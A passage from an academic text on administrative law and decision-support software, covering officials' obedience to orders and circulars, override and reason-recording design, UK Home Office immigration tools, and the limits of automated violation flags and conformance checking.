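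Most public employees must also follow their superiors' instructions. *The obedience dilemma* (Žgur, 2026) compares Slovenian and Italian rules on orders that conflict with the law. A Slovenian official who doubts a spoken order can ask for it in writing, may refuse a written order that requires unlawful conduct, and must refuse if carrying it out would be a crime. An Italian official who considers an order manifestly unlawful must object and give reasons. If the superior repeats the order in writing, the official must carry it out unless doing so would be a criminal or administrative offence. Neither country lets officials follow their own reading of the law whenever they disagree with an order.

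Each objection is strong against an official who acts on sympathy alone, but much weaker against departures that the law provides for. Equal treatment means treating like cases alike, and an applicant in special circumstances is in a different position from other applicants. UWV's practice of changing a rule that is unfair to a whole category also meets the objection about luck, because everyone in the category then benefits. The legality objection is weaker because the council or parliament that wrote the limit may also have written the hardship clause, in which case an official who ignores the clause disobeys that body too.

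The duty to obey has a worse record, and Žgur's example is the "Erased". After Slovenia became independent in 1991, about 26,000 residents from other Yugoslav republics did not obtain Slovenian citizenship. The new Aliens Act provided only that it would apply to them after a deadline. On 27 February 1992, the day after the deadline, the interior ministry sent local offices an unpublished circular instructing them to resolve these people's status and "clean up" the registers. Local officials removed more than 25,000 people from the register of permanent residents. Those people lost the right to live in the country and, with it, their work permits, pensions and health care. The Constitutional Court found the Aliens Act unconstitutional on this point in 1999, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Slovenia in 2012.

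Žgur argues that training and hierarchy teach officials to respond to the source of an instruction rather than its content. An Italian police officer, quoted in the chapter from another study, explained why he followed the ministry's reading of immigration law: "our career depends on the manager, on the ministry". The evidence does not fully support Žgur's conclusion. Žgur assumes that the Slovenian officials could have known the order was unlawful, but the country's courts, including its Supreme Court, upheld the removals for years. The chapter's evidence also does not rule out that some officials protested internally.

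Still, a status label is much like a circular. It comes from the top of the organisation, it contains someone's interpretation of a statute, and the official at the counter usually sees the conclusion without the text behind it. Officials who obey circulars out of habit will probably obey labels too, so an override button alone will not make them use the room the law gives them to depart from a rule.

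### What the screen should offer

A tool should name the kind of obstacle and cite its source, rather than just display "not allowed". The developer has to record both when writing the rule.

A decision-support tool should offer an override only to an official who has the power to depart from the rule. If nobody has that power, the tool should block the action and cite the provision that rules it out. If a colleague has it, the override button should send the case to that colleague. The Amsterdam tool cannot do this yet.

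When a case does not meet a statutory condition, the tool should ask which legal exception the caseworker is relying on and list any hardship clause in the rule model. A caseworker's belief that the result is unfair is not a legal exception. The tool should let anyone with the power to decide depart from a policy rule, and it should also ask about special circumstances before a refusal. Following a policy rule can itself be unlawful, and a screen that warns only about departures would miss that mistake. When a caseworker skips a step, the tool should show whether the step is a legal duty that protects the applicant.

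Caseworkers also need a way to report that the rule model is wrong, which is different from asking for an exception. The cancer patients in Colorado, for example, met the legal conditions and needed no hardship clause. The Italian procedure suggests a design for caseworkers who lack the power to decide. They send a written objection, which a named superior or lawyer must answer in writing. This respects the hierarchy and makes that person responsible for the label.

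### The applicant who is 26 over the limit

The caseworker who wants to send the approval letter should first check the income figure of 1,600. If it includes a one-off back payment that the rules do not count as income, the applicant may be within the limit, and the caseworker would need to correct the figure rather than override a rule.

If the figure is right, the grounds for departing from the limit of 1,574 depend on where that limit comes from. Dutch municipalities must follow national regulations on remission, and a council may be more generous only within bounds. A limit from those regulations or the council's ordinance is a legal condition, so the caseworker needs a hardship clause or an argument that the regulation has a disproportionate effect in this case. If the limit is only the collection officer's own policy rule, article 4:84 applies.

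On either basis, being 26 over the limit is not in itself a reason to depart from the rule. An official who waives 26 for one applicant has no grounds to refuse the next, who is 30 over. The applicant needs a circumstance that distinguishes the case from others with the same income, such as the cost of caring for a seriously ill partner. That cost could qualify if the rules ignore it and it leaves the household with far less to live on than a household with an income of 1,574.

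A caseworker whose mandate covers such exceptions may then grant the remission. If the mandate covers only ordinary grants, the caseworker has to pass the file to the collection officer with a proposal. If the caseworker keeps meeting applicants with the same care costs, the municipality should change how it counts them or, where national rules prevent this, ask the ministry to make the change.

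## What the recorded motivation must say, and what it does

Suppose the caseworker grants remission to the applicant with an income of 1,600 because of the ill partner's care costs. A colleague who opens the file a year later will find an income over the limit and an approval letter. In the recorded motivation, the caseworker has to explain why remission was granted despite the income. Verheijen designed a field for this motivation, but neither Dutch prototype has one, so evidence on how officials use such a field has to come from elsewhere.

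### From the override to the file

The text box should open only for officials with the mandate to make this kind of exception, and anyone else should get a proposal form. If the tool let an official without the mandate enter reasons and then send the letter, it would record an unauthorised decision without preventing it.

The tool can fill in the rule, its source, the computed status and the figures, which it already has. The caseworker adds the circumstance that sets this applicant apart, the evidence for it, and the legal ground for the exception. This reduces typing and directs the caseworker's attention to the part that needs thought.

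If the mandate requires a second official to countersign, they must do so before the letter goes out. The countersigner needs the payslips and invoices as well as the motivation, since even a well-written motivation can misdescribe them.

The recorded motivation belongs in the case file, beside the step it explains, together with the facts and the version of the rule model used at that moment. Otherwise a later reader may compare the reasons with a limit that has since changed. If a case goes to objection, the authority must normally let the people concerned inspect the documents before the hearing, so the caseworker should expect the applicant to read the motivation.

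An official who handles a similar application next month also uses the recorded motivation to see how far the exception reaches. The people who maintain the rule model use it to see whether the rule omits a relevant factor. If the motivation is only "special circumstances", it gives neither of them much help.

### Codes, free text and a second official

Coded reasons from a menu are quick to enter and easy to count, so an authority can see, for example, that forty overrides this year concerned care costs. But the designer has to foresee the reasons, and people who cannot find theirs, or don't want to look, choose the catch-all option. The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, had this problem with IPIC, a tool that recommends action in immigration cases. According to *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), a complaint by the London-based campaign group Privacy International,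 the ministry's evaluation found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often when they rejected a recommendation, and it included a proposal to amend the list.

Free text lets users record circumstances that nobody foresaw. In the kidney clinics' alert system, researchers learned more from the typed comments than from the menu choices. But free text is harder to count, and if the box accepts any text, a user can enter just a full stop instead of a reason.

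Approval by a second official is the only one of these methods that can stop a bad override before it takes effect. It takes two people's time, and it fails if the second person has too little, as with the Shanghai pharmacists who had 30 seconds to respond. It can also push officials towards one decision. The Home Office had another tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, for reviewing whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. According to Privacy International's reading of the training materials, a quality check could send back a decision to move someone to a less intrusive handheld device, but a decision to keep the ankle tag led only to a report with feedback. A caseworker who wanted to avoid having a file returned therefore had a reason to keep the tag on.

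For remission, a code, a short explanation and limited review would be enough. The caseworker picks a code for the type of obstacle, so that the authority can count cases by type, and writes two or three sentences in every case. Only exceptions outside the caseworker's own mandate go to a second official, the collection officer, who then has few enough to read each one carefully.

### Two motivations for the same applicant

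The following texts are invented. They assume that the limit of 1,574 is the collection officer's own policy rule and that amounts are in euros a month. A poor motivation might read:

> Income only slightly over the limit. Difficult home situation, discussed by phone. Remission is reasonable here.

The text would fit hundreds of other applicants, even if every sentence in it is true. Being slightly over the limit is not a ground for departing from it, and the word "difficult" leaves out what the caseworker found out and how.

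A good one might read:

> Our policy rule sets the limit at 1,574 and does not count care costs. The applicant pays 140 a month for night care for a seriously ill partner. Neither the insurer nor the municipality reimburses this (invoices March to May, insurer's letter of 3 June). That leaves 1,460, which is 114 below the limit. The rule is meant to spare households that cannot pay the tax from their income, and refusing would defeat that purpose. I depart from the limit under article 4:84 of the General Administrative Law Act, for this tax year only. I made this decision under the senior caseworkers' mandate.

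The applicant received the remission, so a challenge is more likely to come from someone else with an income of 1,600 who was refused and has heard about this case. On objection or appeal, the authority has to explain why it treated two people with the same income differently. It can't do that with the poor text. The good one identifies a cost that justifies the difference if the second applicant doesn't have it. If the second applicant does have it, the authority should grant them the remission too.

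A reader can also dispute the good motivation line by line, for example by arguing that the invoices do not add up to 140 or that the rule has a different purpose. If the limit turned out to come from the council's ordinance, the reviewer would see immediately that article 4:84 was the wrong ground.

The text mentions that the partner is seriously ill, because the exception depends on it, but leaves out the diagnosis. Caseworkers who have to write more will tend to include more about people's health and families, which the authority then has to protect.

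### Reasons for the citizen and reasons for the file

Article 3:46 of the Dutch Act requires every decision to rest on sound reasons, whether or not the official agreed with the software. The notice must normally state those reasons, but the authority may omit them if it can reasonably assume that nobody needs them, as it often can when it grants exactly what someone asked for. The remission applicant may therefore get a two-line letter without reasons. The notice is least likely to give reasons when an override favours the applicant, so if the official doesn't record them in the file, they may not be recorded anywhere.

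A refusal letter, by contrast, must give the reasons. Article 4:82 lets the letter refer to a policy rule, so "Your income is above the limit in our policy rule" can be enough for an applicant who has raised nothing special. The letter cannot refer in the same way to a choice that exists only in the software. For example, if the people who encoded the rule decided to count a holiday allowance as income and the municipality never published that choice, the caseworker cannot justify a refusal by writing that the system always counts it.

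The Council of State went further in May 2017, in a case about nitrogen permits that relied on calculations by the AERIUS program. It held that authorities using such software must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind it, fully, in good time and without waiting for a request. Otherwise neither citizens nor the court can check the decision. Under Dutch law, officials must therefore also give reasons when they follow the software's output. The software can generate most of the wording, which saves time, but a refusal may then contain a statement that the applicant's interests were weighed when nobody weighed them.

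Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, requires the EU's own institutions to give reasons for their decisions. In *YS and Others* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that people could not invoke article 41 against Dutch immigration authorities, although the right to good administration also reflects a general principle that national authorities must respect when they apply EU law. A municipality's duty to give reasons for a local tax decision comes from the Dutch Act.

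The same case concerned the "minute" that Dutch immigration officers wrote for each draft decision, an internal document explaining their legal analysis to a reviewing colleague. Until July 2009, the service gave applicants their minute on request. It stopped because the requests took too much work, people misread the analysis, and officials had begun to record less of their discussion in the minutes. The Court held that data protection law gave applicants a right to the personal data in the minute, but not to a copy of the legal analysis, which was not itself their personal data. Three years later, in *Nowak*, the Court treated an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers as the candidate's personal data, so an authority may be unable to keep a written assessment of a person secret.

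*"We Would Never Write That Down"* (Petersen, Christensen, Harper and Hildebrandt, 2021) describes another reason caseworkers leave things out. When staff at a Danish job centre fitted unemployed people into the formal categories, they relied partly on informal judgments of people's character, which they negotiated with each other and revised as they went. They could have written these judgments down, but they thought it morally wrong to fix them in a record. The study concerned data for predictive AI, not overrides, but the same reluctance applies to a box marked "reason", where a caseworker who believes that one applicant is trying hard and another is not will write something else.

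Officials' reluctance to record passing impressions partly protects applicants, who should not have them attached to their names for years. It becomes a problem when an impression decided the case and the recorded reason hides this. An authority can explicitly forbid basing a decision on a ground that the official would be unwilling to show the applicant. Notes meant only for colleagues, such as a suspicion that the encoded limit is out of date, can go to the people who maintain the rules without appearing in the letter.

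### Reasons only for disagreement

If officials must give reasons only when they depart from the tool, agreeing with it is easier. A caseworker with thirty files and an hour left may follow the tool's labels to avoid writing justifications, so overrides can become rare even when they are allowed.

IPIC, short for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, is the best-documented example in use. The Home Office first piloted it in 2016. It runs on written "business rules" and does not learn from data, so it counts as rule-based decision support. While the Dutch prototypes compute whether a step is lawful, IPIC identifies people who are subject to immigration control and recommends an enforcement step, such as preparing someone's removal from the country. The caseworker has to judge whether that step is appropriate and lawful.

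Outsiders know the screens mainly from partly redacted training manuals that the ministry released after freedom of information requests. For each recommendation, the manuals show tabs with personal details, documents, barriers to removal, family status and vulnerability. The caseworker can accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. Accepting requires no explanation. Rejecting requires a reason from a drop-down menu, with a box for comments. In the rules on returns, putting a case on hold also requires a reason.

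Under several sets of rules in the manuals, a caseworker has 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. After a rejection, staff must also update other systems so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again. The manuals give little guidance on how to weigh the information. For digital reporting, where people on immigration bail report to the authorities online, staff learn to accept only appropriate recommendations and to check that the personal details are correct.

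In *Automating the hostile environment* (2024), Privacy International worried that heavy workloads would lead officials to start "rubberstamping recommendations", because accepting took much less work. On 18 August 2025 the group filed its complaint with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It called these differences in effort "design nudges" and argued that they made the processing unfair, since accepting is more likely to harm the person concerned and should receive closer scrutiny. It also argued that this kind of human review might not count as meaningful, which is a legal question with its own test.

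In the dispute over releasing the manuals, the Home Office had already said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject any they consider inappropriate, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them, according to ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). It also said that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. Computer Weekly approached the ministry for comment for its article on the complaint, *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, but printed no reply.

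The ministry is at least partly right about the work. Privacy International itself quotes the manual on digital reporting, which requires staff who accept a recommendation to set the person up by hand. Accepting can therefore take longer than rejecting, and a tired caseworker might have a motive to reject. But this work is clerical and does not make the caseworker consider whether the step is right, whereas a caseworker who rejects must at least choose a reason from a menu.

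The manuals also give a good reason for asking only about rejections, which is that the answers help the ministry find faults in the rules and the data. An authority that wants to repair its rule model learns more from a disagreement than from "I agree". The general argument for the asymmetry is equal treatment, since departures from a rule can allow favouritism. Dutch law has a similar asymmetry. An authority that follows an official adviser's report may refer to it for its reasons, if the report contains reasons and the citizen has it. If the authority departs from advice required by statute, it must explain why.

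That comparison works better for a legality checker than for IPIC. An official who follows a label based on a correctly encoded statute can rely on the legislator's reasons. A recommendation to start removing someone doesn't come with such reasons, because the law gives the ministry a power to act and a person has to decide whether to use it in this case. So agreeing with IPIC is an exercise of power that someone should be able to explain.

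The design's effect on decisions is harder to establish. According to the ministry's evaluation, users accepted more cases than under the earlier process. Privacy International treats the rise as a sign of rubber-stamping, but it could equally mean that IPIC found more suitable cases. Only an independent check of accepted cases could show which explanation is right, and the existing checks are limited. The ministry said it tests a random sample of data from the rules once a year, which tests the rules more than the reviewers. For one set of rules, officials sample individual recommendations and may overturn them.

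The GPS tag tool shows how a form can give the reasons for agreement in advance. Privacy International found ready-made texts for keeping someone on an ankle tag, keeping them on a handheld device and moving them from one to the other, but none for ending the monitoring. The texts also stated that the tool had considered proportionality, so a caseworker who had not considered it would still sign a document that looked reasoned. Of 1,768 reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, 16 ended the monitoring. The figure doesn't measure wrong decisions, because some of the people tagged may well have needed monitoring, but the lack of a ready-made text would have discouraged caseworkers from ending it. The ministry says it stopped using the tool in August 2023. Privacy International disputes this, citing a letter from May 2024 that mentions an automated recommendation.

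### What the regulator has done

The ICO's 2024 decision notice ruled that the Home Office could withhold parts of the manuals because publishing them might help people evade immigration controls. The regulator had read the unredacted documents and accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool, but it did not test how carefully caseworkers review a recommendation.

Privacy International has asked for an order to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to bring them into line with the law (*PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*). Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that the regulator was investigating. The group's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists no ruling. In October 2026, Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among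 the tools the ministry was trying out or using, and called it opaque.

The ICO has meanwhile drafted new guidance on automated decisions, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. In its draft impact assessment for that guidance, from May 2026, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. By June 2026, critics were threatening legal action over thousands of complaints that they accused the ICO of ignoring, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

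In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over a border system called Helios. The case is relevant to the design of motivation fields because officers noticed errors and wrote them down, but their reports went to people who couldn't act on them. Under the old border system, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. When Helios replaced it on 2 October 2024, users could no longer amend a record and had to report the error to the owner of the original data, without any dedicated system for doing so. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which no longer had the means to act on them. The Home Office had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, so the recipient could hardly tell whose record was wrong. As a result, border staff wrongly detained people for extra checks, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded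 after personal information failings at UK border* (2026).

### Whether giving reasons improves decisions

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task with an automated aid. The aid sometimes missed a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction that the other instruments contradicted. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors in both situations than students who did not.

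The experiment supports holding officials accountable for the accuracy of all their decisions, although it is often taken as support for asking them to justify overrides. The students answered for their accuracy even when they followed the aid, and a rule that demands reasons only for departures would have left those cases unexamined. The students were also novices in a short session who expected to be questioned, unlike a caseworker who has typed reasons for three years without hearing back.

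Lerner and Tetlock concluded in their 1999 review of this research that accountability makes people think more self-critically mainly when they learn of it before they decide and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who know the audience's view tend to adopt it, and those who have already committed themselves mostly defend what they did. A red "not allowed" shows caseworkers the organisation's view before they have formed their own, and a text box that opens after the click encourages them to defend their decision.

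A more recent experiment on the effort gap, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, 2025), gave more than 2,700 people a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. Some participants had to correct each error they flagged, while others only had to flag it. Those who had to make corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. The participants were not officials and nobody's benefit depended on their answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to casework. Its direction is what critics of IPIC would expect, with people disagreeing less when disagreeing takes more work.

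Hospitals have the longest experience with requiring reasons for exceptions. Many record systems have a "break-the-glass" function for emergencies, when blocking access could be fatal. It lets a doctor or nurse open a patient's record without the usual access rights after entering a reason, which is logged. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system that relied heavily on this function. Staff used it so often, and in so many departments, that it was no longer an exception. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and most of the reasons were ready-made or uninformative.

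The informative reasons still showed which staff regularly needed records that their normal rights did not cover, so the hospital could have widened those rights and kept the emergency function for emergencies. Forty overrides for care costs would similarly suggest that a municipality's policy rule does not cover a regular need.

### Closing the effort gap

If caseworkers had to give reasons for every decision, they would probably paste the same sentence under each routine agreement, and reviewers would stop reading the reasons, judging by the break-the-glass logs.

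Asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements takes far less time. If an office makes 10,000 decisions a year that follow the tool, giving reasons for all of them at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, while a 5% sample would take about 42. The tool should tell caseworkers that any agreement may be sampled, and it should select the case before showing the status, so that they write down their own view first. That would meet Lerner and Tetlock's two conditions, at least for the sampled cases. It is an open question whether a 5% sample would keep caseworkers attentive in the other cases, and an agency could test this by varying the rate between teams.

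Where the possible outcomes have sharply different consequences for the person, it makes more sense to require reasons based on the outcome than on whether the caseworker agrees with the tool. In IPIC, caseworkers would be asked for a sentence of explanation whenever they accept a step towards detention or removal. In the remission case, they would have to answer the question about special circumstances before refusing, and would still have to justify an override.

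An authority can also make it easier to disagree. A caseworker could hold the letter back with one click on "I disagree" and write the reasons later that day. The deadline for changing one's mind should be the same whether the caseworker first agreed or disagreed. Any catch-all option in a menu should come with a text box that the caseworker must fill in.

Recorded motivations don't help if nobody answers them. Someone with authority over the rule model should read them every month and tell the caseworkers what changed as a result, or that the rule was right. The Home Office's border officers sent 87 requests in ten days, so staff will write when they think it matters. The Home Office had not arranged for anyone to use those requests.

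## Violation flags after the action

Suppose the caseworker has recorded the partner's care costs, confirmed the warning and sent the approval letter to the applicant with an income of 1,600. The rule model still contains a limit of 1,574, so the program registers a violation, and in Verheijen's design a red sign appears beside the completed step. The sign shows only that the step did not fit the encoded rules, so someone still has to find out whether the caseworker broke the law or used a lawful exception, or whether the model is wrong.

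### What raises a flag

An action raises a flag if it is not enabled when someone performs it. In eFLINT, later changes neither remove a violation nor create one. The violation stays in the record even if the applicant's income falls to 1,500 the following week. A proper grant to another applicant does not become a violation if, a week later, that applicant's income rises to 1,600.

A duty raises a flag when one of its violation conditions becomes true while the duty exists, even though nobody has done anything. The Amsterdam model's duty to process applications still lacks such a condition. A developer could add one by copying the auction example of van Binsbergen and colleagues, in which the winning bidder has to pay without undue delay:

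```
Bool decision-period-over

Duty decide-application
  Holder caseworker
  Claimant applicant
  Violated when decision-period-over()
```

A timer in the case system would make `decision-period-over` true after eight weeks. The tool built by Steketee and colleagues runs a separate copy of the interpreter for each case, so a single yes-or-no fact is enough. The violation lasts only as long as the duty to decide, so if the caseworker decides in week ten, the program stops reporting it. The tool therefore has to copy the flag into the case file as soon as it appears, or the authority will have no record of how often it decides late.

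A caseworker can miss a deadline through a series of permitted actions, for example by consulting colleagues and checking registers until the eight weeks have passed. According to van Binsbergen and colleagues, with a few extra lines of Clingo code the newer interpreter can search for every sequence of permitted actions that ends in a breached duty. A developer could run that search before deploying the tool.

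### One flag from the remission case

A reviewer needs more than a red sign. Participants in Verheijen's tests found the sign puzzling. The flag on the approval letter should link to the recorded motivation and to the facts and rule-model version stored with it.

Neither eFLINT interpreter can trace the chain of rules behind a fact, but the original one keeps a history of executed steps, so a developer can go back to the state just before the letter and try a different step. The developer can write the explanation by hand for a single comparison between two numbers, but this would be much harder for a status that depends on twenty linked rules.

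Next, a colleague who did not handle the case reviews the flag. Suppose the colleague does this the same afternoon and the office posts its letters the next morning. The next step depends on what the colleague finds.

- The motivation says only that the home situation is difficult, and the caseworker can't name anything that sets this applicant apart. The reviewer holds the letter back, and the caseworker reopens the application. The breach has been repaired. If the letter had already gone out, the authority might have had to let the remission stand.
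- The motivation describes the night care and cites the invoices, and the limit is the collection officer's own policy rule. Article 4:84 covers the departure, so the reviewer accepts it as justified. The flag stays in the file, because the departure did happen, but it no longer counts as a breach.
- The city raised the limit to 1,650 a month ago and nobody updated the model. The caseworker acted lawfully, so the reviewer withdraws the flag and reports the rule. The people who maintain the model then have to look for other applicants affected by the old limit, including those whom the office refused.

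The reviewer may also find that the 1,600 includes a one-off back payment that should not count. The reviewer then withdraws the flag and the caseworker corrects the income, but the rule stays the same.

Reviewers should close a flag with a label such as "repaired", "justified" or "withdrawn" instead of deleting it. The labels later show whether the problem lay with the caseworkers, the data or the rules. No one has yet tested this procedure in the Dutch prototypes. The Amsterdam tool shows violations to its users, but its developers say they still have to regulate supervisors' access to cases.

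### Checking a whole log at once

The tool raises flags one case at a time. An auditor can also check thousands of finished cases together, which computer scientists call conformance checking. According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), every such technique needs an event log, which lists the recorded steps of each case in order, and a model of how the process should run, which amounts to a set of rules. The output shows where each case departs from the rules, and a "fitness" score summarises how closely a case, or the whole log, follows them.

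Dunzer and Matzner (2020), in *Conformance checking*, reviewed 37 publications and found that conformance-checking techniques concentrate on the order of steps and neglect roles and durations. Mandates concern roles and decision periods concern durations, so checking only the order of steps would miss much of what an administrative court looks at. Augusto, Awad and Dumas (2021) do cover deadlines in *Efficient Checking of Temporal Compliance Rules Over Business Process Event Logs*, beginning with the example of a manager who wants to find every case in which staff broke a time limit, such as the period for answering an inquiry.

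A log contains only what people registered, so an apparent violation may be a recording error. *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining* (2026) checked the records of COVID-19 patients against rules written in Declare. All the records satisfied the core clinical rules, such as the rule that staff must assess a patient's urgency before discharging them from the emergency room. The deviations came mainly from missing emergency room visits, which staff may not have registered, and from timestamps in the wrong order. They were more common in stays of less than four hours, where a timestamp that is off by a few minutes can make it look as if a patient was monitored before arriving.

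### Traffic fines in an Italian city

Mannhardt and colleagues, in *Balanced multi-perspective checking of process conformance*, applied the technique to a log from the information system of a local police force in Italy, covering 145,800 traffic fines from January 2000 to June 2012. Most cases were short. In 43% of them, the case ended when the driver paid before the police posted the fine.

The researchers built the model by hand from traffic regulations, knowledge of the process and a draft that software derived from the log. Under the model, the police had to send the fine within 90 days of creating it, and the driver had 60 days to appeal to a judge or to the prefecture, the local office of the national government. The police had to pass unpaid fines on for debt collection.

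For each fine, the program searched for the permitted sequence of steps closest to the recorded one. It counted steps that should not have happened, missing steps and steps with a wrong value. An analyst had assigned a weight to each type of deviation, and the program chose the explanation with the lowest total weight. Wrong fine amounts had a high weight because the law sets the amounts and a police officer is unlikely to get them wrong.

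The average fitness was 0.96 out of 1, which the researchers called very good. Only 53.1% of the fines followed the model completely, and 68,330 contained at least one deviation. Average fitness measures how closely cases follow the model on average, so an authority could score 0.96 while breaking a rule in nearly half of its cases.

The most frequent problem was lateness. The article reports that the police sent the fine too late in 46.8% of cases, and that drivers appealed too late to a judge in 18% and to the prefecture in 15.4%. The prefecture figure must be a share of the fines appealed there, because the log contains fewer than 4,000 forwarded appeals. The other two are probably also shares of the fines that reached the relevant step.

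In another 11,945 cases, the driver had not paid in full within a year and the police had not started debt collection. Forwarding an appeal deviated from the model 79.1% of the time, usually because of a wrong dismissal code. Staff seem to have confused the code for a successful appeal to a judge with the code for a successful appeal to the prefecture. A wrong code and a fine that the police sent too late both count as deviations, but a reviewer would handle them very differently.

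The study also shows that one deviation can have several explanations. In hundreds of cases, the police created a fine (€131 in one example), posted it at a cost of €10, and recorded nothing more. An earlier method, which checked the order of steps before the data, gave the explanation that the driver had paid in full when the police created the fine, which is impossible. The new method's explanation was that the police should have dismissed the fine and never posted it. This is more plausible, but it is only the smallest correction that makes the record fit the model. Only somebody who opens the file can find out whether a payment went unrecorded or the police forgot the case.

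The town council of Carbonia, in Sardinia, tells motorists that they no longer have to pay a fine if the police did not stop them on the spot and do not serve notice within 90 days. The study recommended more police officers, or outsourcing the printing and posting. An authority that trusted its violation flags would also have to consider the drivers who had paid fines they no longer owed.

### Rules and facts that change later

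Before doing that, however, the authority would have to check the rule, because the 90-day limit did not apply for most of the period that the log covers. Law 120 of 2010 cut the limit from 150 days to 90, but only for offences committed after the law took effect, according to the text published by the Polizia di Stato, Italy's national police. The relevant changes to the road code applied from 13 August 2010, according to *Legge 29 luglio 2010, n. 120* (2010), a circular that the interior ministry's Dipartimento della Pubblica Sicurezza sent to police offices. More than ten of the log's twelve and a half years came before that date, so the study's single rule wrongly flagged every older fine that the police sent after 91 to 150 days.

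One of the article's own examples of a late fine may be such a case. The log seems to record delays in hours, since the program accepted another fine with a delay of 1,152 as on time. The late fine's delay of 3,409 would then be about 142 days, which is over the new limit but within the old one. The article does not give the date of the offence. The log is public as *Road Traffic Fine Management Process* (de Leoni and Mannhardt, 2015), so anyone could repeat the check with both limits and count the false flags.

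The Amsterdam tool avoids this mistake by recording which version of the rule model each case uses. An authority still has to distinguish a change in the law from a correction to the model. If the council raises the income limit from January, the old version remains right for December's applications. If a developer discovers that the limit in the model should always have been 1,650, the authority should recheck the old cases with the corrected version. In Colorado, correcting the cancer rule in March 2007 changed future results, but someone still had to find the women the faulty rule had already excluded.

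According to Steketee and colleagues, a developer can change a value such as the income limit for existing cases without breaking the Amsterdam tool, so nothing technical prevents the developer from applying a new limit to cases that should keep the old one. But the developer can't rename a fact, act or duty in existing cases, and removing one may leave the stored case in an invalid state. The tool would need a way to convert old cases to a new model, as database software does for stored records. Van Binsbergen and colleagues have not yet shown how to do this in eFLINT.

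For facts such as income, the tool should also store both the month they relate to and the date the office learned of them. Suppose a caseworker granted remission in March on a recorded income of 1,500, and learns in June that the income had been 1,600 all along. A check based on the corrected income would flag the March decision, but a reviewer could see from the two dates that the caseworker could not have known the correct figure.

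### How many flags are right

Even a fairly accurate check produces many wrong flags when unlawful actions are rare. Suppose officials take 10,000 actions, 2% of them unlawful, and the check flags 95% of the unlawful actions and 3% of the lawful ones. It then flags 190 of the 200 unlawful actions and 294 of the 9,800 lawful ones. The reviewer gets 484 flags, and about 61% of them point to lawful actions.

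If *p* is the share of actions that are unlawful, *s* the share of unlawful actions that the check flags and *f* the share of lawful actions that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This share depends heavily on *p* and *f*, as the table shows for 10,000 actions with *s* at 95%.

| Unlawful actions | Lawful actions wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
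|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 95 | 297 | 24% |
| 2% | 3% | 190 | 294 | 39% |
| 2% | 1% | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| 10% | 3% | 950 | 270 | 78% |

These invented figures illustrate the problem reviewers face. At ten minutes a flag, reviewing the second row takes about 81 hours, of which 49 are spent on lawful actions. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong six times out of ten may start closing flags unread, as doctors do with drug alerts.

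An authority can improve the ratio by correcting faulty rules. The program applies the same comparison to everyone, so one outdated limit produces a false flag every time a caseworker correctly ignores it. If 200 of the 294 false flags came from one such limit, correcting it would raise the share of correct flags from 39% to 67%. Counting confirmed and withdrawn flags for each rule is therefore more useful than counting them for the tool as a whole.

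The 10 missed actions are much harder to find because they are among 9,516 actions without a flag. A random sample of 500 of these would contain about 0.5 missed actions on average.

### Using flags to judge staff

Violation flags listed by name can mislead a supervisor who is tempted to use them to judge caseworkers. Suppose two caseworkers each take 1,000 actions, all lawful. The model wrongly flags 3% of the first caseworker's actions, which involve simple applications, and 10% of the second's, which involve households with illness and irregular income. The second caseworker has 100 flags to the first's 30 and looks more than three times as careless because their cases are harder.

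Caseworkers who know that flags count against them can easily avoid raising any. They can refuse every applicant who is over the limit, including those with a right to an exception, since a refusal raises no flag. They can also change the facts they enter until the button turns blue, as county workers did in Colorado, though for a worse reason.

Still, an authority can't ignore individuals. An official who grants remission to friends will leave a trail of overrides, and the flags may be the only way to discover it. Hulstijn notes that telling violations from exceptional cases is a classic problem in fraud detection, and that a human expert has to verify suspected violations first. Supervisors should likewise look only at flags that a reviewer has confirmed as breaches, and compare caseworkers who handle similar cases.

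### Wrong decisions that raise no flag

A flag marks a breach of the rule model, so a decision that follows a wrong rule raises no flag, even if it is unlawful. If an auditor had checked Colorado's decisions against the system's own rules, every wrongful refusal under the cancer rule would have passed, and a lawful approval that broke that rule would have been flagged as a violation. The arithmetic assumes that the check catches 95% of unlawful actions, which can hold only if the model is nearly always right about the law.

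The tool also raises no flag when a caseworker refuses the applicant with the ill partner without considering the care costs, even though that refusal may breach article 4:84. If the tool required an answer about special circumstances before every refusal, it could flag a caseworker who skipped the question, but not one who typed "none" without asking the applicant.

Hulstijn argues more generally that research on compliance checking has replaced the legal question of whether outcomes meet the law's objectives with the easier technical question of whether recorded steps have certain formal properties, such as the right order, roles and timing. Someone has to choose an interpretation of the law before the software runs the test, and the test can't show whether that interpretation is correct.

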